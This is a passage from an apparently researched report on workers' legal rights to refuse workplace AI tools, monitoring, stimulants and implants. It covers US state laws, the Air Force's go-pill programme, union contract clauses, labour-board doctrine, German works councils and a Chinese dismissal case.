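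California's law is stricter than the EU's in one respect, because it allows employers to monitor for safety only with tools outside the two banned categories. A mine could probably have its truck drivers wear an EEG headband with AI that detects drowsiness under the EU's ban, but not in California. California's ban on neural data covers devices that read the nervous system, and may not cover one that only stimulates it.

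Neither law covers systems that judge behaviour without inferring emotion. HR Dive describes "Patty", an AI assistant in Burger King employees' headsets that can detect phrases associated with friendliness. The company said it intended Patty as a coaching tool, not a way to track individuals. If the software only checks whether a cashier says "welcome" or "thank you", it probably infers no emotion, so a cashier who finds it demeaning could not rely on either ban.

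### Human review of discipline

Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must investigate independently and look for corroboration, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the worker's output or interviews with witnesses. Employees will have a right to know that the employer relied on a system in this way and to request the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*.

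The Act would help the driver who got 20 alerts for checking her mirrors. If her employer wanted to fire her mainly because of those alerts, someone would have to investigate first. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the employer could not act on an output it failed to corroborate. Requesting the data would also reduce the problem the Meta plaintiffs had, because she would not have to guess what the software had recorded.

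The Act would not help a driver who tapes over the camera to avoid being filmed, because her manager would dismiss her for insubordination without using an automated system. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill banned retaliation against workers who exercised their rights under it, but those rights did not include refusing to be monitored.

California's privacy regulations come closer to a right of refusal. From January 2027, they let people opt out when a business uses automated technology in place of human judgment to make important decisions about them, including dismissal. State law also forbids retaliation against employees who use their privacy rights. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to change the result. The opt-out and the appeal apply only to the automated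 decision, so neither lets a worker refuse to be monitored.

### When one worker objects

Laws that ban a practice can protect a worker better than a right to refuse would. From 2027, a call-centre manager in California may not use software that reads workers' moods, so an agent there will not have to object to it. If her manager uses it anyway and fires her for refusing, she can probably sue for wrongful dismissal on public-policy grounds. The ban on genetic tests works the same way. But no ban covers software that counts her pauses between calls, so objecting to it is an ordinary refusal to follow instructions.

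At Meta, by contrast, employees won changes to a lawful program. The company offered pauses and exemptions after more than a thousand people complained together, and it suspended the program after the data exposure. An engineer who had removed the software on her own in April would have risked her job.

Individual workers have more legal grounds to refuse monitoring in Europe. If an employer justifies monitoring by its legitimate interests, an EU employee can object under data-protection law, and the employer must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Employers also usually need a good reason to dismiss someone. In 2022 Chetu, a Florida software company, told an employee in the Netherlands to keep his webcam on and share his screen throughout the working day. He agreed to share the screen but refused the webcam, and Chetu fired him for insubordination. A Dutch court held that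 the dismissal was invalid and that filming him all day violated his right to private life. It ordered Chetu to pay him about €75,000.

Superior Wood, which ran a sawmill in Queensland, Australia, fired Jeremy Lee in 2018 for refusing to register his fingerprint for its new attendance scanners. The following year a full bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, ruled the dismissal unfair. Australian privacy law required Lee's consent to collect his fingerprint, so the company could not lawfully order him to consent. The Commission added that if he had signed under threat of dismissal, his consent would probably not have been genuine. The Illinois Act would treat the same signature as a valid release.

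## Stimulants, implants and brain devices at work

Unlike a fingerprint scanner, cognitive augmentation changes the body. Few civilian employers have asked workers to accept such changes so far. The US Air Force has offered its pilots stimulants for decades, asking them to sign a consent form first, so its experience is the best guide to what happens when workers decline.

### The Air Force's go pills

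The stimulant pilots call a go pill is usually dextroamphetamine, an amphetamine also prescribed for ADHD. Elliott (2003), in *Program keeps pilots awake, alert*, reported that the Air Force gave it in 5- or 10-milligram doses, which wear off after about four hours, and only to fighter and bomber crews, because larger aircraft can carry spare pilots. General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force chief of staff, banned the pills in 1992, but the service later brought them back, according to ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed*. Starting in 2003, it also approved modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, first for bomber crews.

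Regulators had not approved dextroamphetamine for keeping healthy people awake, so pilots had to consent to it. They first tried the pill on the ground, supervised by a flight surgeon, a military doctor who looks after aircrew. The consent form made taking the pill voluntary and barred punishment for declining. But if a pilot declined when the drug seemed necessary, the commander, on the flight surgeon's advice, could find the pilot unfit to fly that mission.

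Many pilots declined go pills. In an anonymous survey of 464 fighter pilots after the 1991 Gulf War, 57% said they had used the pills during the fighting. Use ranged from 3% to 96% across units and was highest in those that flew long patrols, according to the US Department of Defense (1996). Schultz and Miller (2004), in *Fatigue and Use of Go/NoGo Pills in F-16 Pilots*, surveyed 19 pilots in the last week of a three-month deployment in 2001–02. All flew sorties of more than eight hours, and three took no go pills on them. Most of the 19 thought they could fly a long sortie without the pills. Seven of the 16 who used them had difficulty sleeping afterwards, and 18 of the 19 took sleeping pills during the deployment.

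Declining therefore did not automatically ground a pilot in that squadron. No public record appears to exist of how often commanders elsewhere used their power to ground someone who declined. Navy pilots relied on coffee and cola and had used go pills only three times in two years, according to Military.com's *Navy* (2003).

### The Tarnak Farm bombing

On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying F-16s near Kandahar, Afghanistan. They saw gunfire from Tarnak Farm, where Canadian soldiers were holding a live-fire exercise. Schmidt took it for an attack and dropped a laser-guided bomb, which killed four of the soldiers and wounded eight. He dropped it seconds before air controllers could confirm whether the fire was hostile, according to Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm*. The Air Force charged both pilots with involuntary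 manslaughter.

Both men had received go pills for the mission. At a hearing in January 2003, Umbach's lawyer argued that the pills might have impaired the pilots' judgment (Lawrence Journal-World, *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*). The defence also claimed that the Air Force routinely forced pilots to take them (Buncombe, 2003, *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'*). On the day the hearing opened, the Air Force published Elliott's article, in which Colonel Tom Hyde said that pilots took the drug with their "full consent" and could leave it behind.

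The evidence that the pills had impaired Schmidt was weak. According to Dawn, a fellow pilot testified that Schmidt had defended his decision and never blamed the pills. Umbach, who was on the same mission and had taken the same pills, had warned Schmidt over the radio to make sure the troops were not friendly.

According to Air Force Magazine (2003), the hearing officer advised against a court-martial, and the Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges in June 2003. Umbach received a reprimand and retired. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him about $5,700 and reprimanded him for "willful misconduct" (quoted in Chicago magazine's *Harry Schmidt's War*). The Air Force therefore never had to prove in a full trial that its pilots were free to refuse.

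### Whether a pilot can refuse freely

Soldiers have less freedom than civilian employees, since they cannot simply resign and may go to prison for disobeying a lawful order. A form that rules out punishment therefore gives pilots substantial protection. But a pilot who loses a mission may feel punished even if the form doesn't count the loss as punishment, because missions matter to a pilot's reputation and career.

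One way to judge the commander's power is to ask what would have happened without the pill. Suppose a pilot has slept four hours and faces a nine-hour sortie. If the commander would have grounded anyone that tired, the pilot who declines the pill is no worse off than if it didn't exist, and the pill is a genuine offer. But if the Air Force schedules nine-hour sorties after four hours' sleep because it has the pill, a pilot who could once have flown a reasonable schedule unmedicated now has to take the drug or not fly.

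Schultz and Miller's survey gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. One pilot said he slept either four hours or ten depending on the flying schedule, and the squadron had barely enough pilots to fill it. More pilots or steadier shifts would have reduced the need for stimulants. A civilian employer could create a similar need by cutting night staff, then offer modafinil to those who remain.

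Ediger wrote in *Ethical Considerations in Use of Medications by Military Aircrew* that flight surgeons have a duty to make sure consent is truly voluntary, and listed three safeguards: protection for people who refuse, effective education, and oversight by a relatively neutral body. The Air Force's form provided only part of the first safeguard. Oversight was not neutral either, since the flight surgeon and the commander approved the pills, according to Stars and Stripes. Ediger, himself a military doctor, thought pressure to use drugs probably came more often from the aviators than from their commanders, and a rule against coercion by superiors would not address pressure from aviators.

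### How well augmentation works

The case for requiring workers to take stimulants depends on how much the drugs help, and they help rested people very little. Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues (2019) pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials of modafinil in healthy adults who had slept normally. Modafinil raised their cognitive test scores by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) estimated gains of 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, and found no significant benefit from dextroamphetamine.

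Averages across many tests could hide a larger benefit for one ability. The review *Pills or Push-Ups?* found that modafinil consistently improved attention, mainly in people who started with low scores, but might impair creative and flexible thinking. But in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (2020), Repantis, Bovy and colleagues gave 48 healthy men modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine, and found that caffeine improved sustained attention while modafinil had no significant effect on any cognitive test.

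Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested stimulants on a task closer to office work, in which 40 people chose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. People worked harder on stimulants than on a placebo, but their solutions were no better and often worse. An employer that judged staff by visible effort might wrongly conclude that the drugs had improved their work.

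Stimulants help more after a night without sleep, which is when pilots and hospital doctors might want them. Colin Sugden and colleagues (2012) kept 39 junior doctors awake overnight and then gave them modafinil or a placebo. Those on modafinil did better on tests of planning and working memory and made less impulsive decisions, but they were no better at simulated surgical tasks.

Electrical stimulation usually means passing a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026), in *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, cite one study in which it helped people detect targets during a long, dull task, and another in which magnetic stimulation reduced mental fatigue in nurses after a night shift. Pooled results are less encouraging. Josefien Dedoncker and colleagues (2016) found that one session over the front of the brain made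 healthy people react about 0.10 standard deviations faster but no more accurately. A 2015 review by Jared Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on cognition. Single studies probably look better partly because researchers seldom publish small studies that find nothing.

Brain implants have so far gone to patients, such as people with paralysis who use them to control a computer. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at a job.

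These results would make it hard for an employer to claim undue hardship. A firm loses almost nothing by excusing a rested analyst from taking modafinil, whereas it may lose four hours of her time a week by excusing her from using a coding assistant.

### Appel, Greely and the duty to enhance

The bioethicist Jacob Appel argued in *When the boss turns pusher* (2008) that the law should leave adults free to take enhancing drugs but stop employers and insurers from discriminating against those who decline. He based his proposal on the genetic non-discrimination bill that became law that year. The comparison with genetic discrimination suits stimulants better than AI tools, because current evidence suggests that a rested worker who refuses modafinil does her job about as well as one who takes it. The comparison would weaken if a much better drug arrived.

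Henry Greely and colleagues (2008), writing in *Nature*, were more welcoming to the drugs, which they put in the same broad category as education, sleep and exercise, all of which change the brain. This raises an awkward question for Appel, because employers may require a degree, and earning one takes years and also alters the brain. Greely and colleagues still thought employers should not generally require enhancement. They allowed exceptions for particular occupations where it would make the work substantially safer, and were willing to reconsider their general position for any drug that proved safe and effective enough.

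Others have suggested that some workers may have a duty to enhance. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* quotes a report by the Academy of Medical Sciences and other British academies, which raised the possibility that the public would come to demand enhancement from surgeons and air traffic controllers. The argument is that a surgeon already has to accept small burdens for her patients' sake, such as scrubbing her hands. If a safe pill prevented fatal mistakes, a surgeon who refused it would be putting her patients at risk to avoid a minor inconvenience.

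The argument is valid if such a pill exists, but modafinil did not improve the manual skill of the tired doctors in Sugden's study, and it can cause headaches, insomnia and, rarely, a dangerous rash. A surgeon who is too tired to operate can also usually hand the patient to a rested colleague, which is safer than taking the drug. The argument could still apply to people whom nobody can relieve, such as the pilot of a single-seat fighter six hours from base, but Greely and colleagues' exception would require evidence that the drug made the flight substantially safer. The Federal Aviation Administration imposes the opposite duty on airline pilots, who may not fly on modafinil or amphetamines.

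### When rivals augment

Workers can feel compelled to use cognitive augmentation even when no one orders them to. Greely and colleagues called this indirect coercion, and Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf expect it to come from both enhanced colleagues and AI systems.

Suppose a large firm pays a $20,000 bonus to the more productive half of its analysts. The analysts are equally able, so each has an even chance of the bonus, worth $10,000 on average. A new pill lets anyone who takes it outproduce anyone who does not, but its price and side effects together are as bad for each analyst as losing $4,000.

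| | She takes the pill | She declines |
|---|---|---|
| No colleague takes it | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Every colleague takes it | $6,000 | $0 |

Each worker does better by taking the pill, whatever her colleagues do. If they all take it, each ends up with $6,000, and they are all worse off than if nobody had. A law against requiring the pill would not help them, because the firm never has to mention it. To avoid this outcome, the workers would have to agree to abstain, as athletes do under anti-doping rules, or the firm would have to stop basing pay on rank.

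If the imaginary pill were modafinil, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would raise her chance of the bonus from 50% to about 55%. That is worth roughly $1,000, less than her $4,000 cost. She would need a gain of about half a standard deviation to break even. Indirect coercion by stimulants should therefore be weak at present among well-rested people who know the evidence. But many people don't know it, and *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a stark gap between what people expect of these drugs and what they do. An analyst who wrongly believes that her rivals' pills work may feel the same pressure as if they did.

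### Bans on compulsory microchips

American legislation on implants mainly covers microchips the size of a grain of rice, which sit under the skin of the hand and can open doors or log someone in to a computer. In early 2006 CityWatcher.com, a surveillance company in Ohio, had chips implanted in two employees who volunteered. That May, Wisconsin became the first state to forbid requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, under the Wisconsin Legislature's *2005 Wisconsin Act 482* (2006). Violators can face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The sponsor, Marlin Schneider, wanted to stop companies from tracking employees' every move, according to RFID Journal's *Wisconsin Governor Signs 'Chip Implant' Bill* (2006).

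According to *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers* (Gioino, 2026), Washington became the fourteenth state with such a law in March 2026. No American company was requiring chips at the time. The bill's sponsor, Brianna Thomas, called it "a thoroughly preemptive strike". Joel McEntire, a legislator who thought it was an overreaction, pointed out that there was no injury or case to respond to.

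Legislators had several reasons to act early. An employee cannot remove an implant at the end of a shift, so it could follow her to church or a friend's house, which was one of Thomas's worries. Early bans also placed little burden on employers, because none had built its operations around chips and a plastic badge opens the same doors. Nobody opposed the Washington bill at its committee hearings.

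### Refusers who are passed over

Wisconsin's law forbids only requiring a chip implant, so it offers little protection to a worker who loses a promotion or a bonus for refusing one. The law did not prevent Three Square Market, a technology company in the state, from offering its staff chips in 2017, because they could decline. The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer told Gioino that if an employer strongly encourages something, workers may wonder, "is my job in jeopardy if I don't?"

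Indiana addressed that problem in a law that took effect in July 2020, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Device implantation as a condition of employment* (2020). Employers there may not make an implant a condition of a job, a particular position or extra pay. The statute, published in FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 22. Labor and Safety § 22-5-8-2*, also bars them from discriminating in pay, benefits or terms of employment against an employee who refuses. An engineer who lost a $5,000 bonus for refusing a chip would have a claim in Indiana and probably none in Wisconsin.

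The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2303* (2026) instead bars employers from even requesting that an employee or job applicant have a chip implanted, and it lets workers sue for damages. The law does not mention lesser penalties, but an employer that cannot ask has difficulty penalizing anyone for refusing. If some employees get chips on their own initiative and the company then favours them, a worker who is passed over would have to argue that the favouritism amounts to coercion. Nevada avoids this problem by restricting voluntary chips too, according to the Carnegie Council (2024), but that overrides people who want one.

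Washington's law covers only devices under the skin that hold an identification number and personal information that a scanner can read, so it would not cover a brain implant that raised alertness but stored no such information. Indiana's law covers any implanted, injected, swallowed or inhaled device, and its definition of a device includes a "molecular device", according to Counsel Stack's *Indiana Statutes § 22-5-8-1*. A lawyer might argue that this phrase covers a stimulant, but courts would probably treat an ordinary pill as a drug. Neither law covers a stimulation headset, which a worker can take off.

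A civilian worker who refuses a stimulant has little specific protection. If her manager hands out modafinil without a prescription, he is breaking federal drug law, and the rule that protects people who refuse to commit a crime should protect her. That rule no longer helps if the company sends her to a doctor who prescribes the drug. If she has ADHD, disability law lets her decline medication, but only if she can do her job without it. A healthy worker in Texas would be in much the same position as the nurses who refused vaccines at Houston Methodist.

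### Neural data and the UNESCO recommendation

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024, but these laws offer employees limited protection. Colorado and Connecticut exclude people acting as employees, while California includes them and lets them restrict how an employer uses sensitive data. The laws cover information that a device takes from the brain, so they would not help a worker who objects to electrical brain stimulation. According to Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf, a proposed federal law would also cover devices that alter the nervous system, but it would start with a study and recommendations.

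The broadest protection is in the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025. It covers devices that read or change the brain. It says governments should make sure that neurotechnology at work is strictly voluntary, that workers actively opt in after receiving full information, and that they can opt out at any time. It also says employers should use neural data only for purposes that workers have agreed to. The Recommendation does not cover drugs, so it does not protect workers whose employers press them to take modafinil.

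It is also not binding (UN News, 2025), and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Its most unusual provision goes beyond individual consent by asking employers to consult workers and their collective representatives before introducing neurotechnology, and to make the decision jointly with them. For the analyst whose colleagues are all taking the pill, a joint decision would be more useful than a personal right to decline, because the staff could agree that nobody's bonus should depend on taking it.

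## Union contracts and works councils

UNESCO recommends that employers and their staff make joint decisions about neurotechnology, but few American employers make decisions about technology this way. Unionized workers can bargain over AI, however, and Hollywood's screenwriters have won a contractual right not to use it.

### The screenwriters' clause

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and no issue resonated more than AI, according to Fortune (2023). Under the AI article of the contract that ended the strike, published by the Los Angeles Times (2023), a studio "may not require, as a condition of employment, that a writer use" any generative AI program that produces literary material, such as scripts, story outlines and dialogue. The contract gives ChatGPT as an example of such a program.

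The clause protects writers who refuse to use AI tools, but it doesn't protect those who refuse to work from AI output. A studio may have a writer base a script on an AI-generated story, as long as it discloses where the story came from. But if it asks her to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay, it must pay her at least the minimum fee for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for starting without any assigned material. That pay rule probably discourages the practice more than a right to refuse would.

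A studio can also require writers to use AI that does not generate written material, such as a program that detects plagiarism. It is less clear whether a studio could require a writer to use a chatbot to summarise research, because a summary is written material but probably not literary material.

The studios had their own reason to agree. American copyright law does not protect text that no human wrote, and a studio's scripts are worth less if rivals can copy them. That is why the contract also requires writers to get the company's consent before they use AI. A software company has less to fear from machine-written work, so it would give up more by accepting a similar clause.

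If a studio breaks the rule, the Guild can file a grievance and take it to arbitration, so the writer does not have to hire a lawyer. The Guild's *Know Your Rights* guide tells members to contact Guild staff if a company asks them to use AI. No arbitration over the clause appears to have become public. Writers move from project to project, so a producer who dislikes a writer's refusal can hire someone else next time, and it would be hard to prove that the refusal was the reason. But Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* explains that the Guild bargains with all the major studios at once. A writer who leaves one major studio therefore has the same right at the next, and no studio gains an advantage over the others by requiring AI.

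The 2026 contract (WGA, 2026) left the clause unchanged. Its only new AI term requires a company to notify the Guild in writing if it is paid to license scripts for training a commercial AI system. The contract runs until 1 May 2030. By then, studios may use assistants that both check scripts for plagiarism and draft scenes, and the clause does not settle whether studios could require writers to use one only for checking.

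### Librarians, teachers and reporters

Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan have a broader right. Their 2025–29 contract, which the teachers' union AFT quotes in a toolkit for negotiators, leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work "at the discretion of the Employees", based on their professional judgement. An archivist can therefore decline an AI cataloguing tool without giving a religious or medical reason. But the quoted clause does not mention performance reviews, so an archivist who received a poor rating for declining might have to argue that it violated the clause.

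In April 2026 the California Faculty Association (2026), the union for faculty at California State University, proposed that "neither the use of nor refusal to use AI" could be a basis for disciplining faculty or for personnel decisions such as promotions. By 29 June the union had added an exception for jobs or assignments where AI use is "a stated requirement". The university could use that exception to avoid the protection by adding AI use to its job descriptions, much as employers can try to avoid accommodating a worker under disability law by listing a task as an essential function. HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools* reports that the university pays OpenAI $13 million a year for AI tools, which gives it a reason to want people to use them.

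The Seattle Education Association's *Artificial Intelligence Proposal* (2026) would stop the district from requiring teachers to use AI in whole-class or small-group teaching, but not from requiring it for planning lessons or writing to parents.

Graduate employees at the University of Oregon have bargained over how much work someone without AI must finish. Under a June 2026 text from their union, GTFF (2026), the university would have to say in advance which assignments require AI, so that objectors could apply for others. AI use also "shall not be assumed when calculating GE [graduate employee] workload". An instructor who grades 60 essays by hand would then get enough hours to do so.

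Journalists' contracts mostly restrict the employer. At the New Republic, staff may use generative AI to support their editorial work, but not "as a primary tool" for creating it, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Staff at EdSource, a California education news site, have demanded something closer to a right to refuse AI output, by taking their names off stories that involved AI without their consent, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

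Contract limits on AI can spare workers from having to refuse it. Politico's contract required managers to warn the union and negotiate before using AI in ways that significantly affected people's duties. According to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, managers introduced two tools without warning or negotiation, one of which wrote coverage of the Democratic National Convention. The union took the company to arbitration and won, and Politico dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). A contract that only requires discussion can also help. Staff at the Community Colleges of Spokane, in Washington State, kept new AI features in their teaching software switched off because the college had not discussed them first, as their contract required (NEA, *Bargaining AI in Higher Ed*).

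### How common these clauses are

AI clauses are spreading quickly in union contracts. The NewsGuild, the main American union for journalists, counted more than three dozen contracts with AI terms, then 58, then between 85 and 90 by July 2026. Most of those terms seem to cover notice, layoffs and the labelling of AI content.

Nobody knows how many contracts let workers decline AI. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of technology clauses collects examples but does not measure how many workers they cover. The best survey is *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), which asked 1,634 union members in early 2025 about automated management and monitoring. About 38% said their contract had at least one clause on the subject, most often a duty to notify workers. That figure depends on members' knowledge of their contracts,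 and close to half did not know enough to say. None of the six kinds of clause in the survey was a right to refuse.

Explicit rights to decline are probably rare. In 2024, a task force of the California teachers' union CFT recommended a "right of refusal of use without reprisals", but the American Association of University Professors' 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* found that faculty still lacked meaningful ways to opt out.

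### The Ontario hospitals

Employers often resist even weak AI clauses. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked 57 hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. Ontario hospital workers may not strike, so an arbitration board sets the terms the two sides cannot agree on. On 17 August 2026 the board rejected the proposal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board found that the agreement's existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The decision applies to 14,000 staff until March 2027.

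The board had a reasonable point, since a duty to announce technological change still applies when the technology is AI. But the general article may not apply when a hospital adds an AI feature to existing software, which is how many staff will first encounter AI. Boards like this one also try to reproduce the deal the two sides would have reached on their own, so they rarely grant something new before other unions have won it by bargaining. The screenwriters got their clause by striking for nearly five months, which the hospital staff could not do.

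### One engineer and five

Most private-sector workers in the United States have some collective protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union machinists in Baltimore who had walked out of a freezing workshop, and their employer had to take them back.

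A worker who acts alone usually has no such protection. Kenneth Prill, a truck driver, lost his job after he refused to drive a vehicle with faulty brakes and reported it to state inspectors. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled in 1984 and again in 1986 that Prill had acted only for himself. He would have been protected if he had spoken for his colleagues or tried to organise them.

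Also in 1984, the Supreme Court considered the case of James Brown, who had refused by himself to drive a rubbish truck because he thought its brakes were bad. His union contract barred the company from requiring drivers to take out unsafe vehicles. The Court held that a worker who invokes a right in a union contract is continuing the group's action, even if he is alone. A screenwriter who refuses to use ChatGPT and cites the Guild's clause is in the same position as Brown, but an engineer who refuses without a contract is in Prill's.

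Suppose a software firm without a union orders its engineers to use a coding assistant every day and counts the tokens each one uses. The firm can dismiss an engineer who tells her manager that she refuses to use it because she prefers to write her own code. If five engineers jointly ask the firm to stop counting tokens because they fear the count will decide who is laid off, the firm can say no but cannot punish them for asking. The Meta employees who signed the petition against keystroke recording had the same protection, except for any who were supervisors.

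The five engineers could lose their protection by refusing together. If they stop using the assistant but keep writing code by hand on full pay, the Board would probably treat this as a partial strike, in which workers do only the parts of the job they accept. In 1950 it let a lumber company fire a group of workers who had responded to a pay cut by loading railway cars more slowly. The engineers could answer that they are still doing all of their work and refusing only one method of doing it. That argument is stronger if their output has not fallen, but an employer is normally entitled to choose the method.

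| What they do | One engineer, for her own reasons | Five engineers together |
|---|---|---|
| Object, but keep using the assistant | Not protected | Protected |
| Refuse the assistant and do the rest of the job | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Stop work completely | Not protected | Protected, but the firm may replace them |

The engineers are therefore safer if they strike than if they keep writing code. Strikers lose their pay, and the firm may hire permanent replacements, but it must then offer the strikers jobs as suitable vacancies arise.

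Protection also depends on the reason for the protest. Fear of layoffs clearly concerns working conditions. Five engineers who objected only to the electricity that data centres use would have a weaker claim, because the Act protects action connected to workers' interests as employees. This excludes some of the people with the strongest ethical objections.

The Act does not cover supervisors, independent contractors or government employees, so David Durman, who obtained a religious exemption from a state university, could not have relied on it. Covered workers can complain to the Board for free within six months. They may win reinstatement and lost pay, but not compensation for distress.

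### The duty to bargain

Once workers choose a union, their employer must bargain with it in good faith over wages, hours and working conditions, and may not change these on its own while bargaining continues. A rule that staff must use AI or face discipline probably counts as a working condition. The National Labor Relations Board decided in 1997 that hidden cameras at a Colgate-Palmolive factory counted as one, which helps unions that object to monitoring.

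Employers argue that choosing technology is a management decision and that they only have to bargain over its effects, such as retraining or severance pay. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this position. Harvard rejected the AI language an academic union had proposed and reserved the right to use AI "in its sole discretion". Harvard would bargain over effects only as far as federal law required. A union that signs such a memo may also give up its right to bargain over the decision itself.

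The duty to bargain in good faith does not require either side to agree. If a union wants a right to refuse and the employer does not, they may reach a deadlock, and the employer can then impose its last offer. The union's remaining power is the threat to strike. The duty also requires employers to give a union the information it needs to bargain or to enforce its contract. According to Fox News, the union for technology staff at the New York Times has accused the company of withholding information about its use of AI, and the company disputes this. An individual engineer has no comparable right to find out how her firm uses her token count.

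### German works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an AI assistant that logs each employee's queries normally needs the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay a system and shape its terms but cannot always block it.

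This collective right also protects individuals. German courts generally treat an instruction as invalid if the employer issued it without the council's required agreement. An engineer in Munich could then refuse to use the logged assistant, on her own and for any reason, until the council agreed. An American who did the same would be insubordinate. Once the council agrees, the Munich engineer has to comply unless the agreement lets her decline.

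The right covers monitoring, not the choice of tool. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. Employees used their own accounts, and the company could not see their activity. The court also treated rules for using the chatbot as instructions about how to work, which do not need the council's consent. A German employer could therefore probably require staff to use an assistant it could not monitor without the council's consent, but it would have trouble enforcing the rule. A quota of queries would need the council's consent, since the employer would have to count them.

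Many workplaces have no council, because employees have to elect one, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one.

### A demotion in Hangzhou

Chinese workers cannot form independent unions, but a 2026 case shows how ordinary dismissal law can protect someone whose job AI has taken over. A technology company in Hangzhou paid a man surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the quality of AI output. When AI took over much of that work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he declined.

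The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that Zhou's dismissal was unlawful. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI did not meet this condition, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. A worker who wins such a case can seek reinstatement or twice the normal severance pay.

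Zhou refused a demotion rather than an AI tool. If the company had kept him in his job at the same salary but required him to use AI to check the output, it is unclear whether the ruling would have helped him. The ruling would be more useful to a worker who refused AI tools and whose employer then gave her duties to software and moved her to a worse job. In the United States, an at-will employer could have dismissed Zhou without offering him another post.

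### When the union and the worker disagree

Collective agreements protect workers in ways that individual exemptions cannot. A Michigan archivist covered by one does not have to prove that her objection is religious, whereas Erin Maus might have had to if her employer had contested hers. Unions can also bargain over workloads and bonuses, so that a worker who keeps her job does not lose pay.

A union represents the majority, and most of its members may like the AI tools. It can give up a right to refuse them in exchange for higher pay, as long as it does not act arbitrarily or in bad faith towards the members who wanted that right. Those members cannot easily bargain for themselves. In 1968 a group of Black employees at a San Francisco department store thought their union was pursuing complaints of race discrimination too slowly, so they picketed the store and demanded to negotiate with its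 management themselves. The store fired two of them. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect their picketing, because only the union was entitled to bargain for them. A group of engineers whose union had accepted an AI-use mandate would face the same obstacle if they tried to negotiate their own exemption.

A larger gap in protection is that few workers have a union. According to Axios, unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025. The rate was about 36% in education and libraries, where several unions are now bargaining over a right to decline AI tools. It was 4.4% in computer occupations, which include engineers like those Coinbase dismissed for not signing up for its coding assistants.

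## The productivity argument: one firm's quota of AI queries

Few engineers have a union to bargain for them, so most who refuse AI have to answer their employer's business case alone. The employer argues that AI tools now let people do more work in the same time, so an engineer who declines them produces less for the same pay and her colleagues have to make up the difference. If enough engineers refuse, the firm loses customers to competitors whose staff use AI. On this view, a right to refuse AI lets one worker's preference harm other people.

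Recent evidence from software supports the claim about output. The research group Epoch AI studied the code that engineers contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. On a small but growing share of working days, a single engineer added more than an experienced developer could have produced in 24 hours without AI. AI models made those estimates, and the people who build Codex presumably use it more skilfully than most. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Trials from 2024 or 2025 may therefore understate how much output is lost when a worker refuses AI today.

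An employer that sets a quota also assumes that people who use the tool more get more done. Gong and colleagues' study of a medical-device company shows how that assumption can go wrong.

### Two hundred queries a month

The company, which the researchers call MedTech Corp, has about 9,000 workers in 46 branches across China. In March 2025 it gave everyone outside production an AI assistant built on DeepSeek's language models and trained on the company's own documents. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to get a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month.

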